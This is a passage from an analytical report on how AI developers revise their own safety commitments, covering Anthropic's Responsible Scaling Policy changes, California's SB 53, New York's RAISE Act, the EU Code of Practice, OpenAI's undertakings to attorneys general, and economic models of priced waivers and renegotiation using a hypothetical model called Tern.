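Anthropic had revised this definition in Version 3.4, which took effect a week before July 15, the cut-off date for the models in the August risk report. Version 3.4 specifies that the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR derived a speed-up of 1.97,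 just short of double, from the private version of the report, and that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

A developer that can redefine a threshold while its models are this close to it can decide whether they cross it. There is no good evidence that Anthropic used the July revision that way. In November it declared the threshold met based on its own forecasts, which is the opposite of what a company trying to avoid that finding would do. However, Anthropic has not published some of those forecasts, so outsiders cannot check them.

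Under version 2.0, Anthropic expected that a dramatic acceleration of this kind would require security against theft by states and a strong case that its models were not pursuing harmful aims. It also promised not to train or deploy models without the required safeguards. Under version 3.4, it plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic alignment tests and reports on all three, but crossing the threshold does not by itself require a delay. The two versions word their thresholds differently, so the comparison is not exact, but readers of the older policy would have expected a stop at roughly this point.

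Three weeks after the prospectus amendment, Anthropic announced the delay to its next pretraining run. Amodei hopes to "formalize over time" the voluntary steps he announced that day. If Anthropic writes them into its policy, the board can remove them through the procedure it used in February.

### Did the text allow the change all along?

Anthropic justified the rewrite by citing ambiguous tests, safeguards that no company could supply alone, competitors that might not stop, and the political climate. It had hoped that governments would be ready to act with it by the time its models became very dangerous, but it found Washington hostile to regulation. The company says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes,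 said, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky defends the revision by pointing out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Replying to critics under the post, he wrote that anyone should expect a completely new kind of risk framework to change dramatically, and that he would never have agreed that only the details would change. He was also surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what to whom.

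Before Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, someone complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the bold sentence from the second page, and called such criticism lazy. After the release, Hubinger explained that he had been describing what the conditions were and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change them. Oliver Habryka answered in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. Another commenter had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the link between a dangerous ability and a pause.

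Karnofsky is right about procedure. The board had the power to amend the policy, and nothing in the first two versions exempted the pause. But those versions also indicated what kind of amendment to expect. Version 1.0 described ordinary updates as incremental and provided for substantial loosening in an emergency. Version 2.0 provided for it when a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. These conditions would have had little purpose if the board meant to loosen the policy whenever it saw a good reason. Lawyers often read a specific rule like this as a limit on a more general power in the same document.

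Anthropic was preparing for conditions that had not yet come about. In the introduction to version 3.0, it describes a world in which a careful developer stops while reckless ones carry on, and concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

A defender could reply that revising the policy early and in public was more honest than using an escape clause, and Williams and Freund prefer revision for that reason. The clause would have let Anthropic keep its policy and depart from it under pressure, perhaps while arguing that its own contribution to the danger was small. This is a good defence of how Anthropic made the change, but it does not answer the complaint about what the company had led people to expect. The text gave the board the power to drop the pause, and Anthropic followed its amendment rule. But the text also gave readers good grounds to think the board would drop the pause only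 in circumstances that had not occurred.

### What California and New York require

Until 2026, no American statute set rules for how a developer rewrites its commitments. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

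The statute contains no test for a good justification. Tern's developer could write that a 99 percent filter was too expensive, and the new target would apply without any official having to accept the reason. If the developer adopts the 80 percent target on March 10, it does not have to publish the justification until April 9, 25 days after it releases Tern. However, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new frontier model, so an attentive reader might notice the lower standard sooner. The state attorney general could also argue that a framework does not count until the developer has published it, which would leave the 99 percent rule in force on release day.

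If the developer breaks the 99 percent rule without first revising it, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's sales were running at about $129 million a day in May 2026, so $1 million is roughly eleven minutes of its revenue. The same maximum applies to a materially false statement about following the framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

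New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, follows the same pattern after amendments that brought it close to California's law. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and publish and justify material changes within 30 days. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law. The bill that the legislature first passed in 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the developer could not have escaped that duty by editing its own framework. The amendments removed the duty, so a developer's safety obligations depend mostly on what it writes in its framework.

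### What the EU Code adds

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework and may revise it, but must record in a change log how and why the text changed. Within five business days of confirming a revision, the signatory must give an unredacted copy of the revised framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The signatory must also reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that it is not following the framework.

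Under the five-day rule, Tern's developer would have to send the new text by March 17, two days after release. That is still late, but the Code also limits what the revision may contain. The framework must remain at least "state-of-the-art", and a signatory may continue to develop or sell a model only if it judges the serious risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. The developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it partly sets this minimum itself. However, the AI Office can reject its reasoning, and the duty to assess and reduce serious risks comes from the Act, so it would still apply to a developer that resigned from the Code.

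The EU's maximum fines are also much larger than California's. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $47 billion in annual sales, 3 percent is about $1.4 billion, roughly 1,400 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### Does a duty to keep promises discourage ambitious ones?

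A law that punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose Tern's developer thinks it has a 70 percent chance of achieving a 99 percent filter by release, and a 98 percent chance of achieving a 90 percent filter. If it will release Tern on time regardless, and the penalty for a miss is $1 million, the expected penalty is $300,000 for the ambitious promise and $20,000 for the modest one. Neither sum would trouble a company of this size, but its lawyers would worry more about what comes with the penalty, such as an investigation, a public finding that the company broke its word, and evidence for private lawsuits. They would probably advise putting the 90 percent figure in the legal document and the 99 percent figure somewhere else.

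Anthropic meets its duties under SB 53 through a Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, so a breach of the policy is not automatically a breach of the framework that California enforces. The two documents also define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic says it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the most important measures instead of expanding it to cover "every obligation we face". Nathan Calvin complains that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, which is what one would expect if the lawyers had kept it modest.

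This suggests, but does not show, that SB 53 made Anthropic less ambitious. The company gave other reasons for version 3.0, and weakened its policy mainly where the law would have required little anyway. It has also kept publishing voluntary goals that go beyond the statute. SB 53 still applies to the voluntary policy in one respect after the split, because it separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. If Tern's developer claimed a 99 percent filter in its voluntary policy while running an 80 percent one, the lower figure in its compliance document would not protect it.

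The deterrent effect depends heavily on how much of the standard the developer writes itself. If the law sets a minimum, the developer gains less by promising little, because it must meet the minimum anyway. The original New York bill and the EU Code both set such a minimum. California could also keep its present structure and reduce the penalty for a developer that documents its effort to meet an ambitious target, misses it, and reports the miss before releasing the model.

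### OpenAI's terms with two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to restructure so that its business could raise money more easily. Attorneys general supervise charities, so Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it is based, could have gone to court to oppose the plan. In October 2025, Jennings issued a statement that she did not object, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding. OpenAI accepted conditions in return for being able to restructure, whereas a developer that posts a policy on its website makes no such exchange.

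Under the Delaware terms, the nonprofit keeps control of the business and can appoint and remove its directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit also keeps a safety and security committee, which can require changes to a model or halt its release even if the model is below the company's risk thresholds. The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board and may observe meetings of the business's board, but may not be a member of it.

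The committee's power therefore does not depend on OpenAI's safety framework. If Tern belonged to OpenAI and the company raised its threshold from ten break-ins to twenty on March 10, the committee could still stop the release on March 15. Under the terms, OpenAI can still rewrite the framework, subject to SB 53 and the EU Code. The committee is part of OpenAI, so outsiders cannot count on it to use its power.

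OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its corporate governance. Notice gives the attorney general time to object, and to ask a court to intervene if the change would break OpenAI's undertakings or misuse charitable assets, but it does not give the state a general veto. OpenAI cannot release itself from those undertakings the way Anthropic's board released the company from its promise to pause. It would need the states to agree, or would have to defend its conduct against officials with the power to sue. The public has no vote, and if an attorney general accepted weaker terms, a citizen who had relied on the stronger ones would have little recourse.

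### How a judge decides whether circumstances have changed

When the parties to a US lawsuit settle, they can ask a judge to approve their agreement as a consent decree, which the court can then enforce like any other order. A party that wants to change the decree over the other side's objection must ask the court.

In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the US Supreme Court set out how a federal judge should decide whether to change a consent decree. Inmates in Boston had sued over conditions in an old jail, and in 1979 the local authorities agreed to build a new one with a single cell for each detainee. The number of detainees then grew. In 1989, with the new jail still under construction, the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells. The lower courts refused, relying on an older case that allowed changes only to prevent a "grievous wrong". The Supreme Court held that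 this standard was too rigid for decrees that reform public institutions over many years, and told the lower courts to reconsider the request.

Under *Rufo*, the party that wants the change must prove that the facts or the law have changed significantly since the agreement. It can do so by showing that compliance has become much more burdensome, that unforeseen obstacles have made the decree unworkable, or that enforcing it as written would harm the public. The new terms must be suitably tailored to the changed circumstances, so a judge may not rewrite the rest of the agreement. A court will not normally modify a decree because of events that the party actually anticipated when it signed. A party that anticipated them bears a heavy burden to show that it agreed in good faith, made a reasonable effort to comply and should still be released.

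No court supervises Anthropic's policy, but the test helps rank the company's reasons for version 3.0. The weakest would be the risk that competitors might not hold back, because Anthropic had anticipated this in its escape clauses and, by its own account, the feared situation had not yet arrived. The turn in American politics is a stronger reason, since the company had expected governments to become more willing to act. The strongest is probably RAND's finding that its highest security standard was not yet possible, because a judge might well call a rule requiring that standard unworkable. But while that finding would justify relaxing a security requirement, it would hardly justify removing the promise to pause when any other safeguard is missing.

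Tern's developer would face the same limits if its 99 percent target were part of a decree. It could not get the target lowered by showing that good filters are expensive, because it knew this when it signed. But if attackers invented a technique that no available filter could block more than 95 percent of the time, the judge could lower the target to 95 percent for that technique, keep 99 percent for everything else, and order a review in six months. A settlement of California's lawsuit against OpenAI could produce a decree like this, although a state court would apply its own, broadly similar rule.

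The procedure would have to be much faster than in Boston, where about two and a half years passed between the sheriff's request and the Supreme Court's decision. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in less than five months of 2026. An AI decree would need a judge, or an expert the judge appoints, who could rule within days, and a default that applies until the ruling. If the default were to keep the old target in force, the developer that wants the change would bear the burden of any delay, so it would have a good reason to ask before March 10.

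## When does the option to renegotiate weaken safety incentives, and when does it strengthen them?

A developer that expects a judge or an agency to lower its target after a failure has less reason to meet the target. But if it expects no relief, it may refuse the target. A small model with one developer, one test, one overseer and illustrative numbers shows when each effect is stronger.

### One decision about safety work

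Before the test of Tern's attack filter, the developer can spend $120 million on extra safety work. Tern has a 70 percent chance of failing without the work and a 30 percent chance with it. If Tern fails, the developer has to pause the release, which costs it $500 million. The overseer may instead waive the pause, for free or at a price.

Let *c* be the cost of the work, *d* the amount by which it raises the chance of passing, *L* the cost of a pause, *q* the chance that the overseer grants a waiver after a failure, and *F* the price of the waiver. A failure then costs the developer (1 − *q*)*L* + *qF* on average. The work makes a failure less likely by *d*, so the developer does it if

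*d*[(1 − *q*)*L* + *qF*] ≥ *c*.

If the overseer never grants waivers, the work is worth 0.4 × $500 million = $200 million to the developer, which is more than its $120 million cost, so the developer does it. If the overseer grants a free waiver 60 percent of the time, the average cost of a failure falls to $200 million. The work is then worth only $80 million, and the developer skips it. If the overseer instead charges $200 million for each waiver, a failure costs $320 million on average, the work is worth $128 million, and the developer does it again. Any waiver price above about $167 million would make the work worth doing.

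With these numbers, a 60 percent chance of a free waiver changes the developer's decision only for work that costs between $80 million and $200 million. The developer would do $70 million of work despite the possible waiver, and would not do $250 million of work even under a rigid clause.

### Whether the developer signs

Suppose now that the developer can refuse the clause, and that signing is worth $240 million to it in goodwill, government contracts and easier recruitment. It signs if the clause costs less than that. If it refuses, it skips the extra work and releases Tern even if Tern would have failed the test.

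| Clause | Cost to the developer with the work | Cost without the work | What the developer does | Chance that it releases a failing Tern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waivers | $270 million | $350 million | Refuses to sign | 70% |
| Free waiver, 60% of the time | $180 million | $140 million | Signs and skips the work | 42% |
| $200 million waiver, 60% of the time | $216 million | $224 million | Signs and does the work | 18% |

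Under the rigid clause, for example, the developer would pay $120 million for the work and still face a 30 percent chance of losing $500 million, for an expected cost of $270 million. The priced waiver lowers the expected cost to $216 million, and the developer is still better off doing the work.

The free waiver removes the developer's incentive to do the work, but it still protects the public better than a refusal to sign, because the overseer stops 40 percent of failures. The rigid clause does worse only because the developer can refuse to sign it. If a statute imposed the clause, the developer would do the work and no failing Tern would reach the public.

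A shorter pause could also get this result without waivers. The developer will sign and do the work whenever a failure costs it between $300 million and $400 million on average, so a pause that cost $350 million would work just as well. However, a pause has to last as long as the repair takes, and ending it earlier would release a failing model, much as a waiver does.

### Which assumptions matter most

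The most important assumption is that signing is worth $240 million under every clause. The developer would sign a rigid promise if customers and officials valued it at $280 million, and would not sign one with free waivers if they valued it at only $100 million. Free waivers appeal to the developer because it gets the same credit for a much weaker promise. It is most likely to get that credit when people have not read the exit clauses, as seems to have happened with Anthropic's old pledge to pause.

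An overseer that does not know the developer's costs could also easily set the wrong price for a waiver. If the work cost $130 million instead of $120 million, a price of $200 million would be too low to make the developer do the work.

The model also assumes that the developer cares only about average costs and knows how likely a waiver is, and that the test is accurate. A more cautious developer would do more safety work under a rigid clause but would be even less willing to sign one.

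### Why the terms of relief should come before the test

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what the parties must do in every circumstance. Oliver Hart and John Moore studied such contracts in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). Kultti's lecture notes, *FDPE IO-Theory Part 2* (2005), describe their setting as one in which a buyer and a seller depend on each other once they have chosen to deal. Each makes investments that the other can see but neither can prove in court, so they have to renegotiate later.

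Hart and Moore found that the parties tend to invest too little, because each pays the full cost of its own investment but must share the benefit when they bargain again. This is the hold-up problem, and it applies to safety work. An overseer might see that Tern's developer had worked hard, but it would be hard to prove to a judge that the developer had done enough safety work, so the clause depends on a test result instead.

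Renegotiation can therefore weaken incentives even when it makes the terms stricter. Suppose Tern passes, but the overseer then demands further safeguards that cost $250 million before it will allow the release. Passing now saves the developer only $250 million, down from $500 million. The safety work is then worth only $100 million, and a developer that expects this demand will skip the work. The incentive depends on how much better off the developer is after a pass than after a failure. Commerce's June 2026 order narrowed that difference if, as Anthropic maintained, strong safeguards had not protected the company from being stopped.

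Kultti concludes from the theory that renegotiation is bad. If the parties can foresee what they will agree to later, they could write it into the original contract, and ruling out renegotiation would also let them choose better terms. This argument is weaker for AI because nobody can list every future test and safeguard. But an overseer and a developer can still agree on what the developer must give in return for a waiver without knowing exactly what will go wrong.

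Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt showed in 1995 that a contract of this kind can solve the hold-up problem. If a court can tell whether the seller delivered, the contract can give the seller an option to deliver at a set price, and the parties then invest efficiently. A waiver with a price set in advance works similarly. The developer knows what a failure will cost before it starts the safety work, and neither side can exploit the other's difficulties afterwards.

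### Why a sensible overseer gives in

Even a firm, honest overseer may grant free waivers. Suppose releasing a failing Tern would do $420 million of harm, while pausing it would cost the developer $500 million and nobody else anything. Once Tern has failed, a waiver saves society $80 million, so an overseer that judges each case on its merits will grant it every time.

The developer can predict the waiver, so it skips the work. Tern then fails 70 percent of the time, and the expected loss to society is 0.7 × $420 million = $294 million. Under a rule without waivers, the developer would do the work, and the expected loss would be $120 million + 0.3 × $500 million = $270 million. The option to waive therefore raises the expected loss by $24 million, even though waiving is the overseer's best decision after each failure.

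*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains this problem, which economists call time inconsistency, with the example of a flood plain where the government does not want anyone to build. If people build houses there anyway, the government's best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government then builds the dams and levees.

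The mathematics is short. Let *S* be society's welfare, *x* the developer's safety work and *p* the overseer's later policy on waivers. An overseer that decides after the work is over treats *x* as fixed and chooses *p* so that ∂*S*/∂*p* = 0. An overseer that commits in advance also counts the effect of its policy on the work, so it sets

∂*S*/∂*p* + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*p*) = 0.

This simplifies the condition in the paper. The extra term is zero only if the policy does not affect the work or the work does not affect welfare. Kydland and Prescott assume that policymakers share the public's goals and know what their actions will do, so better information or better motives would not remove the problem.

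Their argument favours rules, but a rule can allow exceptions. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule may prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as policymakers set those responses in advance. In the example, the overseer could commit to granting every waiver at a price of $350 million. The developer would then do the work, and the expected loss would fall to $120 million + 0.3 × $420 million = $246 million, less than under either of the other policies. The $350 million is not a loss to society because the developer pays it to someone else.

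A related problem arises when money has already gone into a project. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, modelled a bank that cannot tell good projects from poor ones at the start. Suppose a poor project needs $1 million in each of two years and then returns $1.5 million. The bank would not knowingly fund it. But once the first $1 million is spent, another $1 million brings back $1.5 million, so the bank pays. Entrepreneurs with poor projects expect this second payment, so they apply for loans.

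AI developers can benefit from sunk costs in the same way. By the time Tern fails a test, its developer may have trained it, connected customers and perhaps retired the previous model, which makes a pause look wasteful. Dewatripont and Maskin also describe a version in which a project's length depends on the entrepreneur's effort. In that version, the threat to stop funding makes the entrepreneur work, and an expected rescue removes that threat.

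The paper implies that a lender that cares about public welfare will be more lenient than a profit-seeking bank, because it also counts what the entrepreneur gains from finishing the project. An overseer responsible for promoting its country's AI industry would likewise count the developer's lost sales, so it would grant waivers more readily than one responsible only for safety.

Dewatripont and Maskin suggest dividing the power to rescue a project between lenders. In their main model, the first bank runs out of money and has to bring in a second, which cannot see how well the first has supervised the project. The first bank must share the returns, so it supervises less. The unfinished project may then be worth less than the money needed to complete it. If so, neither bank rescues it, and entrepreneurs with poor projects do not seek funding. Dewatripont and Maskin also give a simpler reason,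 which is that two creditors are harder to bring to agreement than one.

If two agencies each had to approve a waiver for Tern, and each independently approved 60 percent of requests, the developer would get a waiver only 36 percent of the time. Even if waivers were free, a failure would then cost $320 million on average, the same as with the $200 million waiver. The developer would sign and do the work, and would have about an 11 percent chance of releasing a failing Tern. In practice, the agencies would probably hear the same arguments and often agree, so the improvement would be smaller.

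Making rescues hard to get also has a drawback. In the paper, lenders that cannot rescue poor projects may also turn away very profitable ones that take longer to pay off. A strict overseer could similarly discourage a developer from trying a promising safeguard that might not be ready by the test date.

### What an exit should cost

Rosendorff and Milner (2001) worked out in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* how large the penalty for using an escape clause should be. Their model has two identical countries that have agreed to keep trade barriers low. In each period, domestic firms put an unpredictable amount of pressure on their government to raise barriers. The government can keep the agreement, accept a penalty to escape it for one period, or break it and end cooperation for good.

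Under mild pressure, a government is better off keeping the agreement than paying the penalty, but under severe pressure it pays and returns to the agreement in the next period. The penalty works best when it is moderate. If it is too low, governments escape so often that the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, a government under severe pressure is better off leaving altogether, and eventually one will. Governments pay the penalty without being forced to, because a country that refuses loses the other's cooperation.

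The model for Tern has a similar range. If waivers are granted 60 percent of the time, the developer skips the work when the price is below about $167 million and refuses to sign when it is above about $333 million. Rosendorff and Milner also found that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because governments take less risk when they sign.

The countries in the paper agree on the best penalty because they are identical. Each may need to escape one day, and each may suffer when the other does. The paper leaves unequal partners for later research, though it suggests that a country that special interests can easily capture would probably prefer a lower penalty. A developer and an overseer are unequal because only the developer asks for waivers. It would like them to be free, which would reduce its expected cost from $216 million to $140 million. An overseer should therefore not expect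 bargaining alone to produce the right price.

Charging for waivers also helps when the overseer cannot tell which developers need them. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) considers agreements between governments with private information about the political pressure they face. Similarly, a developer knows better than its overseer how much a pause would hurt it. If waivers were free for developers in serious trouble, every developer would claim to be in serious trouble. If a waiver costs $200 million, a developer that would lose only $50 million from a pause has no reason to ask for one.

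But willingness to pay shows how valuable a release is to the developer, not how safe it is. Suppose a failing Tern would do $5 billion of harm. Under the priced waiver, the developer has an 18 percent chance of releasing a failing Tern, so the expected harm is $900 million, while the overseer collects $36 million on average. The developer would not sign a clause with a price high enough to cover that harm. For dangers this large, the overseer should not sell waivers, and the clause would have to come from a law, which the developer cannot refuse.

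### An overseer that cannot afford to enforce

The chance of a waiver, which was fixed in the model so far, depends on what a pause would cost the overseer in lawsuits, political pressure and complaints from customers. Suppose the overseer enforces a pause only if that cost is less than $150 million. Before Tern has many customers, the cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $375 million, so the overseer grants a waiver 60 percent of the time. Once hospitals and power companies rely on Tern, the range extends to $1.5 billion, and the overseer grants a waiver 90 percent of the time.

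The $200 million price is then too low. A failure costs the developer only $230 million on average, which makes the work worth $92 million, so the developer skips it. To restore the incentive, the price would have to rise to about $278 million, or to $300 million if the overseer always gave in. In general, the minimum price is (*c*/*d* − (1 − *q*)*L*)/*q*, which approaches *c*/*d* as waivers become more certain.

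An overseer that doubts its own resolve could therefore set the price at $300 million from the start. A failure would then cost the developer at least that much, whether or not the overseer paused Tern. The developer would still sign if it expected a waiver at least half the time.

The higher price also gives the developer less reason to make itself hard to stop. Suppose it could spend $20 million on signing up hospitals early, which would raise the chance of a waiver from 60 to 90 percent. If waivers were free, this would save it $105 million, so it would spend the money on hospitals instead of safety. If waivers cost $300 million, this would save it only $18 million, which is less than the $20 million it would have to spend.

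All this assumes that the overseer can collect the $300 million, but an overseer too weak to stop Tern may also be too weak to make its developer pay. The developer could instead pay a deposit before the test and get it back if Tern passes or the overseer enforces the pause. As with other large penalties, a statute or a licence would be a safer basis for the deposit than a private contract. Forfeited money should not go into the overseer's own budget, because that would give the overseer a reason to grant more waivers.

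### A developer that runs its own test

A developer that tests its own model can also avoid a pause by testing badly. Suppose a thorough test finds every flaw that should make Tern fail, and a weak test finds half of them. The weak test costs the same, and nobody outside the company can tell which one it ran. With the $200 million waiver, a failure still costs the developer $320 million on average, but the weak test makes it half as likely to record one.

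The safety work is now worth only $64 million to the developer, because the weak test would miss half of the flaws the work prevents. The developer skips the work and uses the weak test, at an expected cost of 0.35 × $320 million = $112 million, compared with $216 million for thorough testing and the extra work. The chance that it releases a flawed Tern rises from 18 to 56 percent, which is worse than the 42 percent under free waivers and honest testing.

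A stronger clause can increase the temptation to test weakly. Weak testing saves the developer $70 million when waivers are free and $104 million when they cost $200 million. The higher price makes safety work worthwhile, but it also increases the reward for not finding problems. The pressure that Karnofsky described inside Anthropic fits this pattern.

An overseer could deter weak testing by repeating some of the tests. If it checked one test in four and always recognised a weak one, it would need a fine of at least $416 million to offset the $104 million saving. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be far too small, even if the state caught every case.

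Less legal liability is needed to make the developer do the extra safety work than to make it test thoroughly. If the developer had to pay more than $175 million whenever it released a flawed Tern, it would do the extra work even with a weak test. But it would not switch to a thorough test until that liability reached $800 million. The threshold for testing is higher because the extra work already prevents many flaws and the developer can still buy waivers for some of the flaws that a thorough test finds, so better testing prevents few additional flawed releases.

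It would be simpler to have someone else run the test, or to treat missing evidence as a failure, as the FDA can with a new drug. A weak test would then start a pause instead of preventing one. The outside tester would still need to be independent of the developer. In one variant of Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the first bank and the entrepreneur might hide evidence of a project's success from the second bank to avoid sharing the profits. A developer and a tester that depends on it for future work could similarly both want to hide a failure.

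### What models of AI competition add

The developer in this model has no competitors. By contrast, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers for a large prize. In each round, a developer can work safely, which is slower and more expensive, or take risks. If the winner has taken risks, a disaster may wipe out its gains.

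When risky work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, developers choose safety without any rules if the probability of disaster is above about 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, both developers would be better off if they both worked safely, but competition pushes them to take risks. Below 33 percent, in the model, risk-taking is better for everyone because the prize arrives sooner.

A regulator that punished all risky work would do damage when the risk is low, and often would not know which risk range applied. In the paper's model, developers can instead promise each other to work safely and accept a sanction if they break the promise, while those who do not sign face no sanction. In simulations of 100 developers that copy successful strategies, most openly refuse to sign when the risk is low. When the risk is in the lower part of the middle range, the most common strategy is to sign, work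 safely with other signatories and punish those who break the promise.

The sanction slows the cheater's work, and it has to be effective. If it hurts the punisher as much as the cheater, some developers will sign without intending to keep their promise. This supports penalizing exits and letting an outsider check whether a company has used one. It also supports letting developers refuse to sign, since refusals at least show who is taking risks.

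But the model greatly understates the case for compulsory rules. In the model, a disaster deprives the risk-taker of its prize but harms no one else, which is why a 30 percent chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If a disaster also did outsiders as much harm as the prize was worth, the probability of disaster below which risk-taking is better would fall from 33 to about 17 percent, and larger harms would lower it further. Han and colleagues also assume that signatories can see who has worked safely, and the case of the developer that gains from weak testing shows how important that assumption is.

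*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) analyzes when two companies release AI models that they started developing at the same time. The models become better and safer the longer the companies work on them, but in the paper's main example the first to release gets 70 percent of the market. Each company would like to wait but fears that the other will release first. The table gives the release times Qi calculated and the model quality that the paper's formula implies at each time.

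| Policy | Release time | Quality, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0.38 | 32% |
| A tax equal to the harm from the release | 0.78 | 54% |
| Credible voluntary commitments to wait | 2.40 | 91% |
| A minimum standard set at the best level for society | 2.64 | 93% |

Credible commitments achieve nearly as much as the ideal standard, but commitments that a company can ignore without punishment achieve nothing, and both companies release at 0.38 (in arbitrary time units). The tax resembles a priced waiver, because a company can release a poor model if it pays. The tax helps, but it does not remove the advantage of releasing first. A waiver price that works for a developer with no competitor might therefore be too low for one that is racing a competitor.

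Qi also concludes that compulsory waiting periods backfire, but the paper's equations do not support this. In the model, a company has to announce that its model is finished, stop improving it, and then wait before releasing it. Qi argues that companies would announce earlier to make up for the delay and so release worse models. But the waiting period multiplies the payoffs from going first and from going second by the same factor, which cancels out. Companies would therefore announce when they would otherwise have released, and the same models would come out later. In the paper's example, where an early release does more harm than good, that would be a slight improvement. Qi acknowledges that a delay would improve quality if companies could keep working on their models in the meantime, as Tern's developer can when it repairs the filter during a pause.

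Two assumptions limit what the paper can show about AI. It assumes that the first company to release keeps 70 percent of the market, however poor its model is. With five companies instead of two, the same formulas imply a release at about 0.08, when the models would have less than a tenth of their potential quality. Real customers would be unlikely to stay with such a product. The paper also assumes that better models are always safer. But Tern is dangerous because it is good at breaking into networks, and more development could make it more dangerous. A minimum standard for such a model would have to measure its safeguards separately from its abilities.

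## Are commitments with exits kept?

AI companies have kept some of their safety commitments and missed others, but most attempts to count how many they kept measure what the companies published. A developer that runs every test it promised but publishes little about them can therefore score worse than one that publishes a good policy and ignores it.

### What the scorecards measure

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checks them against documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, at 83 percent, and Apple the fewest, at 13 percent.

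Only one of the eight commitments required the companies to report publicly, so a company that scored zero may have done the work without reporting it. This is most plausible for protecting model weights, since publishing details could help a thief. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, and the average was 17 percent. High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-made images and sound was 92 percent, partly because companies that made neither passed automatically.

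It is also hard to tell from the scores what a commitment achieved. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better. If those practices already fitted in 2023, the companies might have scored well without signing anything.

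Signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments had until February 10, 2025, to publish a safety framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly met every part of the commitment. It gave six of them an F, and its best grade was a B- for Anthropic. There were later twenty signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve that have published a framework and six that have not. Of the other two, IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures among the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories.

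A company can publish a safety framework that promises little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third. The standard was deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best provision from each of its peers would have scored 54 percent. The researchers gave less credit for "may consider" than for "will", and found such loose wording in most frameworks, including on pausing development. A framework with many exits therefore scores badly even if its developer never uses them.

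The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines companies' written policies and their conduct in its grades. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a company survey up to June 3, 2026. Three companies failed overall, and none got higher than a C- for its plans to prevent existential harm. The reviewers chose their own weights, so readers cannot convert a grade into the share of promises a company kept.

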